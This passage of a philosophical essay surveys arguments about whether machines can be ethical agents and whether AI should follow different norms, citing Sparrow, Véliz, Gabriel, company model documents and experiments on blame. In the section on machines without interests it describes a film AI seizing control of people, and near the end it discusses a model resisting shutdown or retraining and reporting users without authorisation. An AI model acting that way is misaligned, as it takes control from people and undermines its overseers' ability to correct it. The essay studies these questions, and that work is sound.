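Adam could ask the doctors how well his father would live if he survived. He could ask a philosopher to explain expected utility or virtue ethics, which might help him see the decision differently. Anyone who knows the subject, or a book, could give him this sort of help. Sparrow thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar decision and speaks about it seriously. Such a person has moral authority because she stands behind her words, and others can tell from her life, her face and her tone of voice that she understands what they mean. A sentiment that would be banal on a tea towel can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it.

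Sparrow argues that because a machine has neither a life nor a face, nothing could distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, so machines can be neither. He also concludes that nobody could teach a machine ethics from textbooks or ethicists' answers, since these contain the words without the people whose lives gave them weight.

Gogoshin replies that someone might read a message on a tea towel, know nothing about who put it there, and decide after some thought to live by it. Sparrow could say that the reader did all the moral thinking, but he would then be granting that people can learn from words with no authority behind them. Authority seems to matter most when a listener cannot yet assess the advice for herself and has to decide whether to take it seriously. A machine's good record might also give her some reason to take its advice seriously. Sparrow rejects this because he thinks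 no one can calculate reliability in ethics. Still, people learn which friends to consult partly from how those friends' earlier advice turned out.

The premise about authority also concerns giving advice, which is different from being ethical. A nurse in her first week has little experience to support her advice, and a patient might reasonably prefer an older colleague's opinion, but she can still treat the patient well. A machine's lack of moral authority is therefore a reason not to defer to it, but it does not show that the machine cannot act ethically.

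Sparrow's thesis is not about the quality of a machine's outputs. Sparrow stipulated that the app matched the experts with "astounding accuracy" and still called Adam foolish. Language models now give fluent advice on cases like Adam's, but people's ratings of that advice, which a later section covers, could not refute the thesis.

The success of language models does cast doubt on a weaker claim, that machine ethics would be of limited use. Sparrow compares a machine's advice to what one might find in a book, but a language model can help much more than a book can. It can ask Adam whether his father ever talked about dying, or point out that Adam has described the three strangers at length and hardly mentioned his father. Sparrow can accept this without changing his theory, because he already allows that anyone can help a person see a decision differently.

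### Whether a machine could feel remorse

Sparrow needs the third premise to extend his argument from advice to action. Suppose a nurse wrongly accepts a patient's refusal and the patient dies. Guilt may ruin the nurse's life, and the family's forgiveness may transform it. Her colleagues may pity her for having become someone who did wrong. Sparrow thinks the decision is a moral one *for her* because such things can happen to her, and he struggles to imagine them ever happening to a machine.

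He could mean either that machines have no remorse or that nobody could find out whether they have any. He says that no amount of output from a machine could remove our doubt about whether the output accurately represents its internal state. On its own, this shows only that we could not verify a machine's remorse, so the machine might still have it.

Sparrow draws on Wittgenstein to argue for the stronger conclusion that attributing remorse to a machine is unintelligible, not just impossible to verify. In his view, we do not usually infer other people's feelings from evidence. We see grief in someone's face, and unless we are at the theatre we have no reason to doubt it. We can distinguish real remorse from false because people have expressive faces and bodies and live alongside us. We could never make this distinction with a machine, so talk of its real remorse has no application.

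This step seems the weakest in the argument. It is usually meaningful to say that something is there even when we cannot tell whether it is. A completely paralysed man cannot show remorse, but he may well feel it. Sparrow could reply that the man used to show remorse and belongs to a kind of being that does. But then attributing remorse depends on a background of shared life, which a machine might acquire. Sparrow says we could attribute remorse to machines if they established themselves as persons through their expressions and their place in our daily lives, but he suspects it would then be unclear whether they were machines at all.

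That reply partly protects the thesis by definition, because any machine that passed the test might no longer count as a machine. The remaining claim is about machines that have no expressive body and no life among people, which include today's language models. Plausibly, nobody has good grounds for attributing remorse to these models, but this is the verification problem again.

Gogoshin instead considers what remorse does. Imagining guilt helps people choose well, feeling it corrects them when they choose badly, and seeing that others are capable of it helps people trust them. Perhaps a machine could detect what is morally significant, and be moved by it, in some other way. Gogoshin adds that dilemmas are only a small part of moral life. People mostly go wrong through weakness of will, impulsiveness, selfishness and inattention, and it is not clear that machines are especially vulnerable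 to these.

This is a fair point about conduct, since the care robot could improve without feeling anything if engineers corrected it after every mistake. But suppose a nurse changed her practice after causing a death and was otherwise untroubled. Her colleagues would probably be disturbed, even if her work was now excellent, because she would seem not to have grasped that someone died because of her. For Sparrow, responding to that fact is part of being ethical, and reproducing the useful effects of remorse does not replace that response.

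### Moral zombies

Functionalists about moral agency think that whatever behaves like a moral agent in the relevant ways is one. Floridi and Sanders's "mindless" morality is the best-known version. *Do others mind* defends another, arguing that requiring moral agents to have inner mental states raises the problem of other minds. We cannot directly observe such states in other people either, yet we readily treat them as moral agents.

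Carissa Véliz, in *Moral zombies* (2021), argues against functionalism with a thought experiment. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one, but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and seem sorry afterwards, all without feeling anything. Véliz regards algorithms as limited versions of this creature, since they match people at certain tasks without any experience. She argues that neither is a moral agent because neither is sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain.

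Moral agents are usually thought to be autonomous, accountable or both. Véliz considers eight senses of "autonomy" distinguished by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly and finds only two relevant, governing oneself and responding to reasons. A tornado moves without human help but is not a moral agent, while a person who imitates everyone around her lacks authenticity but is still one. Véliz then imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. A kind person would offer because the shopper's arms hurt. The robot has no desire to relieve the pain and no idea what aching arms feel like, so Véliz says the situation gives it an instruction rather than a reason.

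Véliz's argument about accountability is similar. To be answerable to other people, an agent must recognise their claims, and she thinks this requires some sense of what it is like to be harmed. The agent need not have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but it must have felt something. In her words, "entities that do not feel cannot value". On this view, Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are the same category, because nothing could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without being sentient.

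Some of her evidence is out of date. She says we can reprogram an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. A user can now give a language model a reason in ordinary English, and the model will often change its answer. Her case therefore has to rest on feeling rather than on any visible difference in behaviour, since the model may change its answer without caring about the reason.

Suppose a woman tells a moral zombie, which behaves like a person but feels nothing, that it is standing on her foot and hurting her. It moves, as a person would, and it would have stayed put if she had not complained. Véliz says it is unclear whether the zombie is responding to her reason. Somebody who already believes that responding to a reason requires feeling will say that it is not, and a functionalist will say that it is. The thought experiment shows what they disagree about, but it gives neither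 much reason to change sides.

Véliz also discusses psychopaths, in reply to the suggestion that algorithms merely need more intelligence. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but they show no real guilt or sympathy, and some philosophers deny that they are full moral agents. This is good evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency, but weaker evidence that sentience is required, because psychopaths are sentient. Véliz accepts this and says that sentience is necessary, because moral emotions depend on it, but not sufficient. Psychopaths also tend to treat people worse than others do, whereas a moral zombie would behave exactly like an ordinary person.

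Her main worry about functionalism is practical. If we call algorithms moral agents, the people who designed and commissioned them may escape blame, and punishing a robot that values nothing would be only for show. This is a good reason to be careful about how we talk, but machines could still be moral agents even if calling them that had bad consequences.

### Praise, blame and consciousness

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), Kenneth Einar Himma starts from the ordinary idea of accountability and argues that moral agency requires consciousness. He says that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong. Someone who lashes out because another person has injected him with a drug that causes uncontrollable rage has not chosen to do so. Knowing right from wrong involves understanding moral concepts, grasping basic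 principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases.

Neither description mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks that both capacities presuppose it. He adds that it is irrational to praise or punish something that cannot experience states such as pride and shame. This last point seems to give the argument most of its force. Giving somebody cases to judge would test much of what he includes in knowing right from wrong, and it is not obvious that passing would require any feeling. His view also does not rule out ethical machines, because he thinks that a sufficiently sophisticated machine that resembled human beings closely enough could be conscious.

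Our treatment of companies is an awkward case for Himma and Véliz. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Simon Courtenage (2023) observes that people blame and boycott a company for dumping sewage in a river, even though they know the company itself feels nothing. Conversely, young children and people with dementia are conscious, but we do not normally hold them responsible. This shows only that consciousness is not sufficient for responsibility. The company example is a stronger objection, but companies, unlike machines, consist of people who can feel shame, and a boycott works by affecting those people.

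In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), Jen Semler therefore imagines a robot rather than relying on companies. The robot has every sophisticated capacity we can give it except phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. It could still have access consciousness, which means that information is available to it for memory and reasoning. Semler argues that this robot could have the four capacities that matter most for moral agency: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

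For example, she argues that acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and that many of these do not feel like anything. Kaitlyn packs her passport for Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding this belief has no feeling to it. Thea may want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. The leading theories of belief define beliefs by what they represent, by their causes and effects, or by the patterns of behaviour they explain, and do not mention feeling.

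The examples are less decisive than the theories. Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people, and Thea may be able to want a marker without feeling anything only because she cares about something else and does feel that. Semler anticipates this objection. She traces Thea's desire back to a wish to share her knowledge, which Semler thinks has no particular feel, and argues that any sense of fulfilment comes after the desire and is not part of it. Someone who agrees with Véliz can still doubt that a being that had never felt anything would want to share its knowledge, or want anything at all. But Semler is right to ask what the feeling adds, and the answer "caring" doesn't explain much if the word just means having the feeling.

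Even if she is right, it does not follow that any existing machine is a moral agent. She says she is not committed to the view that current AI systems possess concepts, and she thinks that having a moral concept requires more than using the word in simple ways.

### Borrowed intentions

Deborah Johnson's objection depends less on feeling and more on where a machine's purposes come from. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, sets out five conditions that behaviour has to meet before it counts as an action open to moral evaluation:

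- The agent has internal mental states, including beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
- The agent does something outwardly.
- The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
- The behaviour has an effect in the world.
- The effect is on someone who can be helped or harmed.

A computer can meet the last four conditions. When a hospital computer turns off a life-support machine, for example, its internal states cause a signal, and the signal harms a patient. Johnson thinks computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states. Even if we described their internal states as mental, computers would not have intentions to act, because these arise from freedom.

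Johnson calls computer systems moral entities but not moral agents, so on her view morality concerns more than the people who use them. Designers build purposes into a computer system, which gives it a kind of intentionality that a falling rock lacks. If a hospital uses a robot that pesters its patients, we should evaluate the designers, the robot and the hospital together, since all three contribute to what happens. This view seems more accurate than treating the robot as morally neutral equipment, and it still leaves people as the only moral agents.

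Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe, in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), raise a problem about freedom. Johnson seems to mean that human behaviour is not fully determined by prior causes, and she admits that this makes that behaviour somewhat mysterious. If moral agency depends on such freedom, then people may not be moral agents either, since whether anyone has it is a standard question in philosophy.

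Johnson also stresses that computers, however independent they become, will always be products of human decisions. But children are too. Their parents supply their genes and much of their upbringing, and both affect the reasons the children later act on. Behdadi and Munthe conclude that a condition strict enough to exclude everything people have designed would probably exclude people as well.

Courtenage tries to identify what is special about design by comparing it with covert manipulation. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and secretly limits what Y can do, so that every action open to Y will hurt Z. If Y picks one because he wants to hurt Z, he is still to blame. Suppose instead that X secretly alters Y's beliefs and desires until Y cannot conceive of doing anything else. Y still does what he wants, but he is not responsible, because X gave him those desires. Courtenage argues that every machine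 is in this second position, because its designers determine both its goals and how it chooses between ways of reaching them.

Courtenage does not think randomness would free a machine, since its designers decided to include the randomness. He thinks the ability to rewrite its own code would not help either, because the machine would judge each change by standards from its original design. Companies are also designed, but their members have wills of their own and can change a company's aims, so he thinks companies, unlike machines, can be responsible.

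The two cases differ, however, because X took something from Y by overriding a will he already had, while a machine had no earlier will for its designers to override. In this respect, design is closer to upbringing. A child's first values come from other people, and she uses them when she starts to question what she was taught. If judging a change by inherited standards is enough to rule out freedom, then the child isn't free either.

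Courtenage partly concedes this. He says that if a design were general enough, the machine might have enough freedom to be responsible, just as people can be responsible despite their teachers' influence. But he does not say how general the design must be, so his argument does not settle whether language models could qualify. Their developers do not specify most of what they learn from text, which makes the design's influence look weak, yet post-training shapes the dispositions with which a model would assess its own training, which makes that influence look strong.

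Even if the argument worked, it would also show less than Sparrow's. We excuse a manipulated person from blame without denying that what she did was wrong. Excusing the machine would likewise mean only that we should not blame it, which the Andersons already accept.

### Who does the ethics instead

If machines cannot be responsible for what they do, the obvious people to hold responsible are those who design and use them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that it becomes harder to hold anyone responsible as computer systems become more complex and people have less direct control over them. Andreas Matthias calls this problem the responsibility gap.

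Sparrow answers that if a machine meets a moral problem its designers or users could not anticipate, one or the other is responsible for what it does, and that when the stakes are high this may be a strong reason not to use the machine at all. This is reasonable when people knew they were taking a risk. A hospital that lets a robot handle refusals at night, knowing that it reads patients poorly, has little excuse for a mistake even if it did not foresee that particular one.

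It is less clear that designers and users do *all* the ethics, as Sparrow claims. When the robot compares a patient's reasons for refusing with the harm she risks, nobody at the hospital or the manufacturer is considering her case. The designers and users may be fully responsible for the result, but either the robot does some of the deliberating or nobody does. Sparrow would have to say that nobody does, and that the hospital has chosen to let a moral question go unconsidered. That would be a serious charge against the hospital, and it gives his argument more practical importance than a dispute about the word "ethical".

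Behdadi and Munthe think that the debate about moral agency should stop. In their view, the debaters often mean different things by "moral agent" and so disagree less than they suppose. They also think that no one can use the existing theories to decide what to do with an actual machine. They propose asking instead how far machines should take part in practices where we normally assume that the participants are moral agents. For the care robot, this might mean asking whether it may accept a refusal without a nurse's confirmation, whether it must explain itself to the patient, and who should answer the family's complaint.

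Véliz finds this approach unsatisfying. She says the question of whether machines are moral agents was a practical one, because the answer tells us whether to hold the machine or a person to account. But accountability includes several practices, and it may make sense to adopt only some of them. A hospital could require the robot to give reasons for its decisions even though punishing it would be pointless. Behdadi and Munthe's approach allows for this, whereas a single verdict on whether the robot is a moral agent does not.

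Their approach does not avoid the old question entirely. For example, whether a patient's family should forgive the robot depends on whether it is a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe suggest erring on the side of inclusion, since they think it is better to treat some non-agents as moral agents than to exclude real ones. Véliz's worry that designers will escape blame is a reason to err on the side of exclusion. Her concern seems more pressing at present, because designers already have an interest in avoiding blame, while it is doubtful that any machine is a moral agent.

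Behdadi and Munthe also point out that any criterion strict enough to exclude machines from our moral practices may exclude some people who belong in them. If taking part requires remorse, psychopaths do not qualify, and perhaps they should not. If it requires an expressive face and body, as Sparrow suggests, people with severe paralysis might not qualify either, and a criterion that excludes them needs changing.

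## The view that machines should follow different norms

A care robot might be subject to different ethical norms from a nurse. Some arguments for this view appeal to the machine's nature, particularly the possibility that it has no interests. Others appeal to its position, since somebody gave it a job, it serves people who disagree about morality, and its developers determine how thousands of copies behave at once. Any of these facts might justify a rule that nobody would impose on a nurse. It is harder to say whether such a rule expresses a new principle or applies an old one to an unusual case.

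### Machines without interests

*There Is No “I” in “Robot”* (Grau, 2011) examines the question through the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which a central computer called VIKI concludes that people will destroy themselves unless robots restrain them. VIKI tries to take control, accepting that some people must suffer to save the rest. Grau notes that the film gives no reason to think VIKI has miscalculated. VIKI is a competent utilitarian, but the film still invites the audience to want it stopped.

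Grau asks whether the usual objections to utilitarianism apply when the utilitarian is a machine. One objection comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagines a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. Williams thinks the man's reason for saving his wife should simply be that she is his wife. If a theory makes him first check whether morality permits him to save her, it cuts him off from the attachments that make his life his own. Susan Wolf, another philosopher, adds that someone who always did the morally best thing would hardly have a life.

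Del, the hero of the film, makes a similar complaint. A robot saved him from drowning because he had a 45% chance of survival, and left behind a girl who had an 11% chance. By the robot's arithmetic, her survival would have to be worth just over four times as much as his to justify trying to save her instead. Del says that a human being would have known better. Grau thinks Del's real objection is that the robot calculated at all.

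Grau argues that this kind of objection has force against human utilitarians but perhaps little against machines. Whether a robot has projects and attachments that morality could threaten depends largely on its designers. He suggests that they may have a duty to leave these out, since it could be wrong to give a robot a life of its own and then make it put morality first.

Grau takes a second objection from Rawls, that utilitarianism ignores the boundaries between people, as the Andersons' pleasure arithmetic did. This objection concerns the victim, so redesigning the robot does not answer it. A patient suffers the same violation whether a human or a robot doctor takes his organs to save others. Grau therefore rejects robots that treat people as utilitarianism would.

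Together these conclusions imply that the robot owes patients what a nurse owes them but lacks the permissions a nurse has on her own behalf. She may go home at the end of her shift while patients still need help. If a patient grabs her by the throat, she may push him away even if he falls and breaks his wrist. Grau does not discuss self-defence, but his reasoning seems to extend to it. A robot that a patient is pulling apart has no life to defend, so it could properly protect itself only for someone else's sake, for example because it is carrying another patient's insulin. It would then have to weigh that patient's need for the insulin against the injury it might cause.

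One principle can nevertheless cover both the nurse and the robot. If everyone may give their own interests some extra weight, a being without interests has nothing to give extra weight to. One principle can also account for Grau's most unusual proposal, that some robots should treat one another as utilitarians would. He has in mind robots that can feel but have no individual identity, and he compares them to most animals, which we may arguably sacrifice for a greater benefit to others. A robot with a strong sense of itself, like the film's Sonny, would be entitled to more. The principle here is that what others owe a being depends on what that being is like, which also explains why a farmer may kill a herd to stop a disease, though no one may kill the people of a village for that reason.

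### If the machine might be conscious

Grau's advice assumes that designers can choose whether a machine has interests. He allows that some robots might develop unpredictably, and this exception is important for trained systems such as language models.

Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, argue that designers face serious difficulties whether or not the machine is conscious. If it is not, it may lack capacities that people rely on in moral decisions, such as empathy. A nurse may notice that a patient who says "I'm fine" is frightened, partly because she can imagine being in the bed herself. Designers of an unconscious robot would have to give it another way to detect that fear.

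If the machine is conscious, this worry is weaker, but the machine may then have moral standing, and it is doubtful whether anyone should create it to do their bidding. It is also harder to specify how the machine should decide. Suppose that staying with a distressed patient would damage a robot and make it suffer. A program that ignores the suffering leaves out someone the decision affects, but if the program counts it, the robot may sometimes be right to leave the patient, and its designers must specify when.

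The dilemma is persuasive as an account of difficulties, and Jenkins and Purves do not need to claim more. A designer might find a substitute for empathy that works well enough on a hospital ward. But the two halves of the dilemma call for opposite precautions, since making a machine more like a person may help it detect what matters to patients, but designers avoid wronging the machine by making it less like a person.

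A further problem is that we may not know which half applies. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems*, Schwitzgebel (2023) writes that AI development may soon produce machines whose personhood is debatable. Suppose a hospital ward catches fire and there is time to rescue either one patient or two such robots. If we treat the robots as persons, we may let a patient die to save two objects, but if we don't, we may abandon two persons to save one. No rule about robots avoids both risks, and gathering more opinions about the robots' status would not remove those risks.

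In *Patiency is not a virtue* (2018), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that societies, which continually rebuild both their artefacts and their ethics, should decide whether machines are to be moral agents or moral patients rather than wait to discover the answer. She assumes that ethics is the set of behaviours that maintains a society. We could build machines as agents or patients, but she argues that neither is desirable, and that we are therefore obliged not to build machines to which we would have obligations.

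Whether to build a machine that can suffer is plainly up to us, but it is much less plausible that we could also decide whether its suffering would matter once it existed. Some slave-owning societies maintained themselves for centuries, but it does not follow that their treatment of slaves was ethical. Bryson's definition of ethics makes this hard to explain. Her practical advice does not depend on that definition, however, and Grau reaches similar advice from the ordinary assumption that a being with a self can be wronged.

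If everyone took Bryson's advice, people would be the only moral agents and patients, as Sparrow thinks they already are. But for Sparrow this follows from what ethics is, while for Bryson it would result from a good policy.

### Norms that come with a job

Even a machine without interests needs a way to determine whom to serve. A robot with no attachments might leave its patient whenever someone across the city needed help more. A hospital would want the robot to stay, most obviously because looking after that patient is its job.

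*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) builds on this idea, arguing that developers should aim for AI systems that meet the standards appropriate to the roles in which they serve people. For a general-purpose assistant such as a language model, the target is the ideal of a good assistant, rather than whatever the user prefers or the whole of human morality.

The proposal also implies that post-training, commonly described as learning human preferences, is an attempt to learn a standard from the scores people give a model's answers. Someone who marks an answer down for being harmful is usually applying a standard that the developer asked her to apply, and may not care about the answer personally. On this account, her scores are evidence about that standard.

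People have roles too. A defence lawyer may keep a client's guilty secret, and a referee may not help the weaker team. But a machine seems special in having nothing besides its role. A nurse can resign, or refuse on religious grounds to take part in an abortion, and hospitals often accommodate this because she has a conscience and a life outside work. If a robot has neither, a hospital doesn't owe it the same accommodation. This is the argument about interests again, and it too concludes that the robot has fewer permissions under a principle that also covers the nurse.

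A machine's ethics cannot rest on its role alone, because some roles are bad. An excellent assistant to a torturer is not ethical, and explaining why requires a standard from outside the role. A machine's role may also be unclear. Nursing has a long history, and nurses know roughly what it requires when a doctor's order seems wrong. A care robot might have a nurse's role, which includes speaking up for the patient, or it might be closer to a piece of equipment that delivers medicine and can talk. The hospital has to decide which, and the role itself cannot provide the moral justification for that decision.

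### Acting among people who disagree

Suppose a patient who depends on dialysis asks whether it would be wrong to stop. A devout Catholic nurse may give her one answer, and another nurse may give her a different one. But if thousands of hospitals use the same language model, every patient who asks it the question in the same way may hear much the same opinion.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that because of this kind of disagreement, developers need to find fair principles for machines that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than the true moral theory. He considers several ways of finding them. One is to look for principles that different traditions already support for their own reasons; human rights may be an example. Another is to ask, as Rawls does, what principles people would choose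 if they did not know their own position in society. A third is to combine people's views through a fair procedure such as voting.

The Andersons also wanted machines to stay out of areas where ethicists disagree, but because they took disagreement as a sign that nobody yet knows the answer well enough to program it. Gabriel's reason would apply even if somebody did know. A company that is right about dialysis is still not entitled to spread its view through every hospital, just as a government that is right about religion would not be entitled to impose one.

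Developers probably cannot meet this demand at present. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three leading methods: collecting moral judgements from large numbers of people, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and writing down principles and having a model judge answers against them. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives good enough grounds for believing a controversial output, or makes it legitimate to act on that output towards someone who rejects it.

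A model giving advice can describe the main views and leave the decision to the patient, but this does not work for every action. The care robot must either remind the patient again or leave her alone, and either choice favours somebody's view of how much autonomy matters. On some questions, waiting for agreement would also be a mistake. For example, a robot should not help to keep someone in servitude just because the people around it find this acceptable.

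Some people already face a demand for public justification. Judges and civil servants often have to give reasons that people of different faiths can accept, and they keep some of their opinions to themselves at work, because they exercise power over people who did not choose them. A widely used model may have comparable influence, depending on how easily people can use something else. If it does, it should be reticent under the same principle that already applies to officials.

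### One decision for every copy

A nurse deciding whether to tell a comforting lie decides only one case, while developers who shape a model's attitude to lying decide every case its copies will meet. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) therefore distinguishes between norms for how a person should act, how an AI system should act in the same situation, and how a designer should program the system to act. Norms for designers may be stricter, since designers have time and foresight that someone at the scene lacks.

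Lying is a good test, because most people think that it is usually wrong but occasionally justified. Suppose that a lie is justified in 1 of every 1,000 cases, perhaps because the truth would help a violent man find his wife. A system can tell whether it is facing such a case with 99% accuracy, and it lies whenever it thinks it is. Over a million cases:

- A lie is justified in 1,000 cases. The system recognises 99% of them and tells 990 justified lies.
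- A lie is unjustified in 999,000 cases. The system misjudges 1% of them and tells 9,990 unjustified lies.

If a lie is justified in about one of every 1,000 cases, a machine whose judgement is right 99% of the time will tell about ten unjustified lies for every justified one. A nurse with the same error rate would do the same in those cases. If this ratio is a reason for the machine never to lie, it is equally a reason for her.

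Whether either of them should lie on their own judgement also depends on how much good or harm the lies do, not only on their ratio. If a justified lie saves a life and an unjustified one misleads somebody about a haircut, the good done by one justified lie may outweigh the harm done by ten unjustified ones. Lying on one's own judgement does more good than never lying if the average justified lie does slightly more than ten times as much good as the average unjustified lie does harm. Accuracy also makes a large difference, since at 99.9% the system would tell 999 lies of each kind.

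A special norm for machines therefore has to rest on something else, most obviously scale. Scale matters if the harm grows faster than the number of lies. Otherwise, having more cases just multiplies the good and the harm alike. A patient who catches one nurse lying can still trust the others, but if patients learn that the model used in every hospital sometimes lies to them for their own good, they all have reason to doubt it, even when it truthfully tells one of them that her lump is harmless.

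Shared errors are a better reason for machines to follow different norms. Suppose two nurses each misjudge 1% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will misjudge the same case only about once in 10,000, so it helps to ask a second nurse. Two copies of a model with the same information will tend to make the same mistake. If they always did, both would be wrong in one case out of 100, and a second opinion would add nothing. A person who found a story that induced one copy to lie could use it on all the others.

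The machine may also have poorer evidence than a human would. It often has only what one person has typed, and it cannot see that person's face, check the account with a relative or wait until tomorrow. Some users try to deceive it, and a system that is 99% accurate on honest descriptions could be much less accurate on deceptive ones.

To test whether these are differences of principle, we can imagine that a million other nurses instantly copied every decision one nurse made, that she communicated with patients only by text, and that strangers tried to fool her all day. She should probably be much less willing to lie than an ordinary nurse, and might be wise never to lie. People who write policies are in a similar position. A hospital manager might tell her own dying father a kind lie, but she would hesitate to write a protocol that told staff to lie whenever it seemed best. Scale, shared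 errors and poor evidence are differences in circumstance that can justify a strict rule for machines and for anyone else in the same position.

### Norms in company documents

AI companies have written norms for their models that no employer imposes on a person. Anthropic published a long constitution for its language model Claude in January 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec and has revised it several times.

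Anthropic asks Claude not to tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present, though Claude may keep its opinion to itself. One reason the company gives is that people will increasingly need to trust what AI systems tell them. Another is that because Claude talks to so many people, a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in the rest.

More generally, the constitution tells Claude to ask what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in its position, then adjust for the differences in its situation. Claude often cannot verify whom it is talking to or consult a colleague, and many people work hard to make it misbehave. It also acts on a huge scale, and because all copies of a model have the same weights, their mistakes are correlated. This procedure closely resembles the test of imagining a person in the machine's circumstances, and it treats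 most of Claude's special norms as consequences of ordinary ones.

Some of the adjustments are large. An accountant who discovered a serious fraud, and whose managers ignored her warnings, might be right to tell the authorities. Anthropic wants Claude, for now, to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, and concedes that this can depart from what an exemplary professional would do. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes would do serious harm, and that society has no system for handling reports from machines. OpenAI's 2025 versions of the Model Spec similarly tell models not to enforce law or morality on their own initiative. They also forbid models from pursuing their own survival or gathering resources as goals in themselves.

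Anthropic's reasons for the rule on reporting would no longer apply if Claude's judgement improved and suitable arrangements existed. This suggests that the rule reflects Claude's circumstances rather than a basic difference of principle, which would not be expected to end. A person in a similar position, such as a new employee who knew little about the company and could not check the documents, should also be slow to call the police.

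The hardest case is whether a machine should accept human correction. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to stop or retrain it. Claude may object openly and decline to help with things it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape, even if it is confident it is right. Anthropic explains that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it, and people cannot yet reliably check whether it does. Anthropic accepts that a model following this rule will sometimes submit when resisting would have been better.

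Part of this has a human equivalent. A surgeon whose colleagues have good reason to suspect that a drug is impairing her judgement should step aside, even if she feels fine. But we would not say that she must let the hospital change her character. If Claude has no interests, retraining it harms nobody, which explains the difference between the two cases. But Anthropic says it is uncertain about Claude's moral status. If Claude does have morally relevant interests, the company is asking it to accept something that ordinary ethics does not require of people, and the rule may need a new principle to justify it. The danger of a powerful system having undetected bad values might justify the rule without a new principle, since people also accept quarantine when they may be carrying a dangerous disease, though quarantine restricts what they do without changing what they value.

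### What people expect of machines

Psychologists have asked whether the public already holds machines to different norms. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) were the first to compare how people judge a human and a robot in the same dilemma, using two online experiments with a total of 316 participants. In the story, four miners are on a runaway train that will hit a wall and kill them. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot decides whether to switch the train to a side rail, which would save the four but kill a miner working there.

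Participants felt more strongly that the robot should sacrifice the one miner than that the man should, and they blamed the robot more than the man for not doing so. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for the man too, but blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

Later results are mixed. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found that people in both Japan and the United States put more blame on robots that failed to intervene. But *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes another experiment by Komatsu and colleagues in which judgements of wrongness did not differ between human and robot agents. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, not on whether it was a machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* concludes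 from earlier studies that blame seems to depend strongly on context.

Experiments give mixed support to the popular summary that people want machines to be utilitarian. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites more than 80 experiments whose authors concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. But in the mine story, only the option that saves more lives requires action, so participants may have objected to the robot doing nothing. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, in which doing nothing was not an option. Contrary to what utilitarianism would suggest, people thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident.

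Chen and Xie used the mine story again in August 2025 with 1,002 American adults. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that the company's engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
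| Engineers, for programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the man and the robot equally favorably on permissibility. The gap of 5.6 percentage points in judgments of what each should do is in the direction that Malle and colleagues found, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven if there were no real difference. These findings do not refute the 2015 result, because they are compatible with a modest difference and Chen and Xie did not ask about blame.

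Mentioning the engineers had the larger effect, reducing the share of people who said the robot should divert the train by 10.4 points. The researchers think this suggests that people apply stricter moral constraints when they can see that humans designed the behaviour. The comparison with the repairman is less clear, since the programmed robot scored only 4.8 points below him, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

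These answers are a poor guide to which norms are right. Every repair robot has programmers, so participants learned almost nothing new about the robot or the miners from the sentence about engineers. Unless that sentence added morally relevant information, the two sets of judgements cannot both be correct. Also, 89 participants, nearly 9% of the sample, said that diverting the train was impermissible and that it should happen. There may be a way to reconcile these answers, but the share of participants who gave them is about the size of the effects under discussion.

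It is even harder to infer different norms from differences in blame. People may hold the repairman and the robot to the same norm but blame the repairman less for freezing because they can imagine his panic.

Public attitudes still matter in practice. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) relays the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan's point, similar to Susan Leigh Anderson's about driverless cars, that even a strict utilitarian should care whether people will accept a machine. It adds that reflection has changed moral intuitions before. On Gabriel's view, attitudes matter more directly, since fair principles are ones that people could endorse. But he means endorsement after reflection, and a quick answer to a hypothetical about a train is weak evidence of that.

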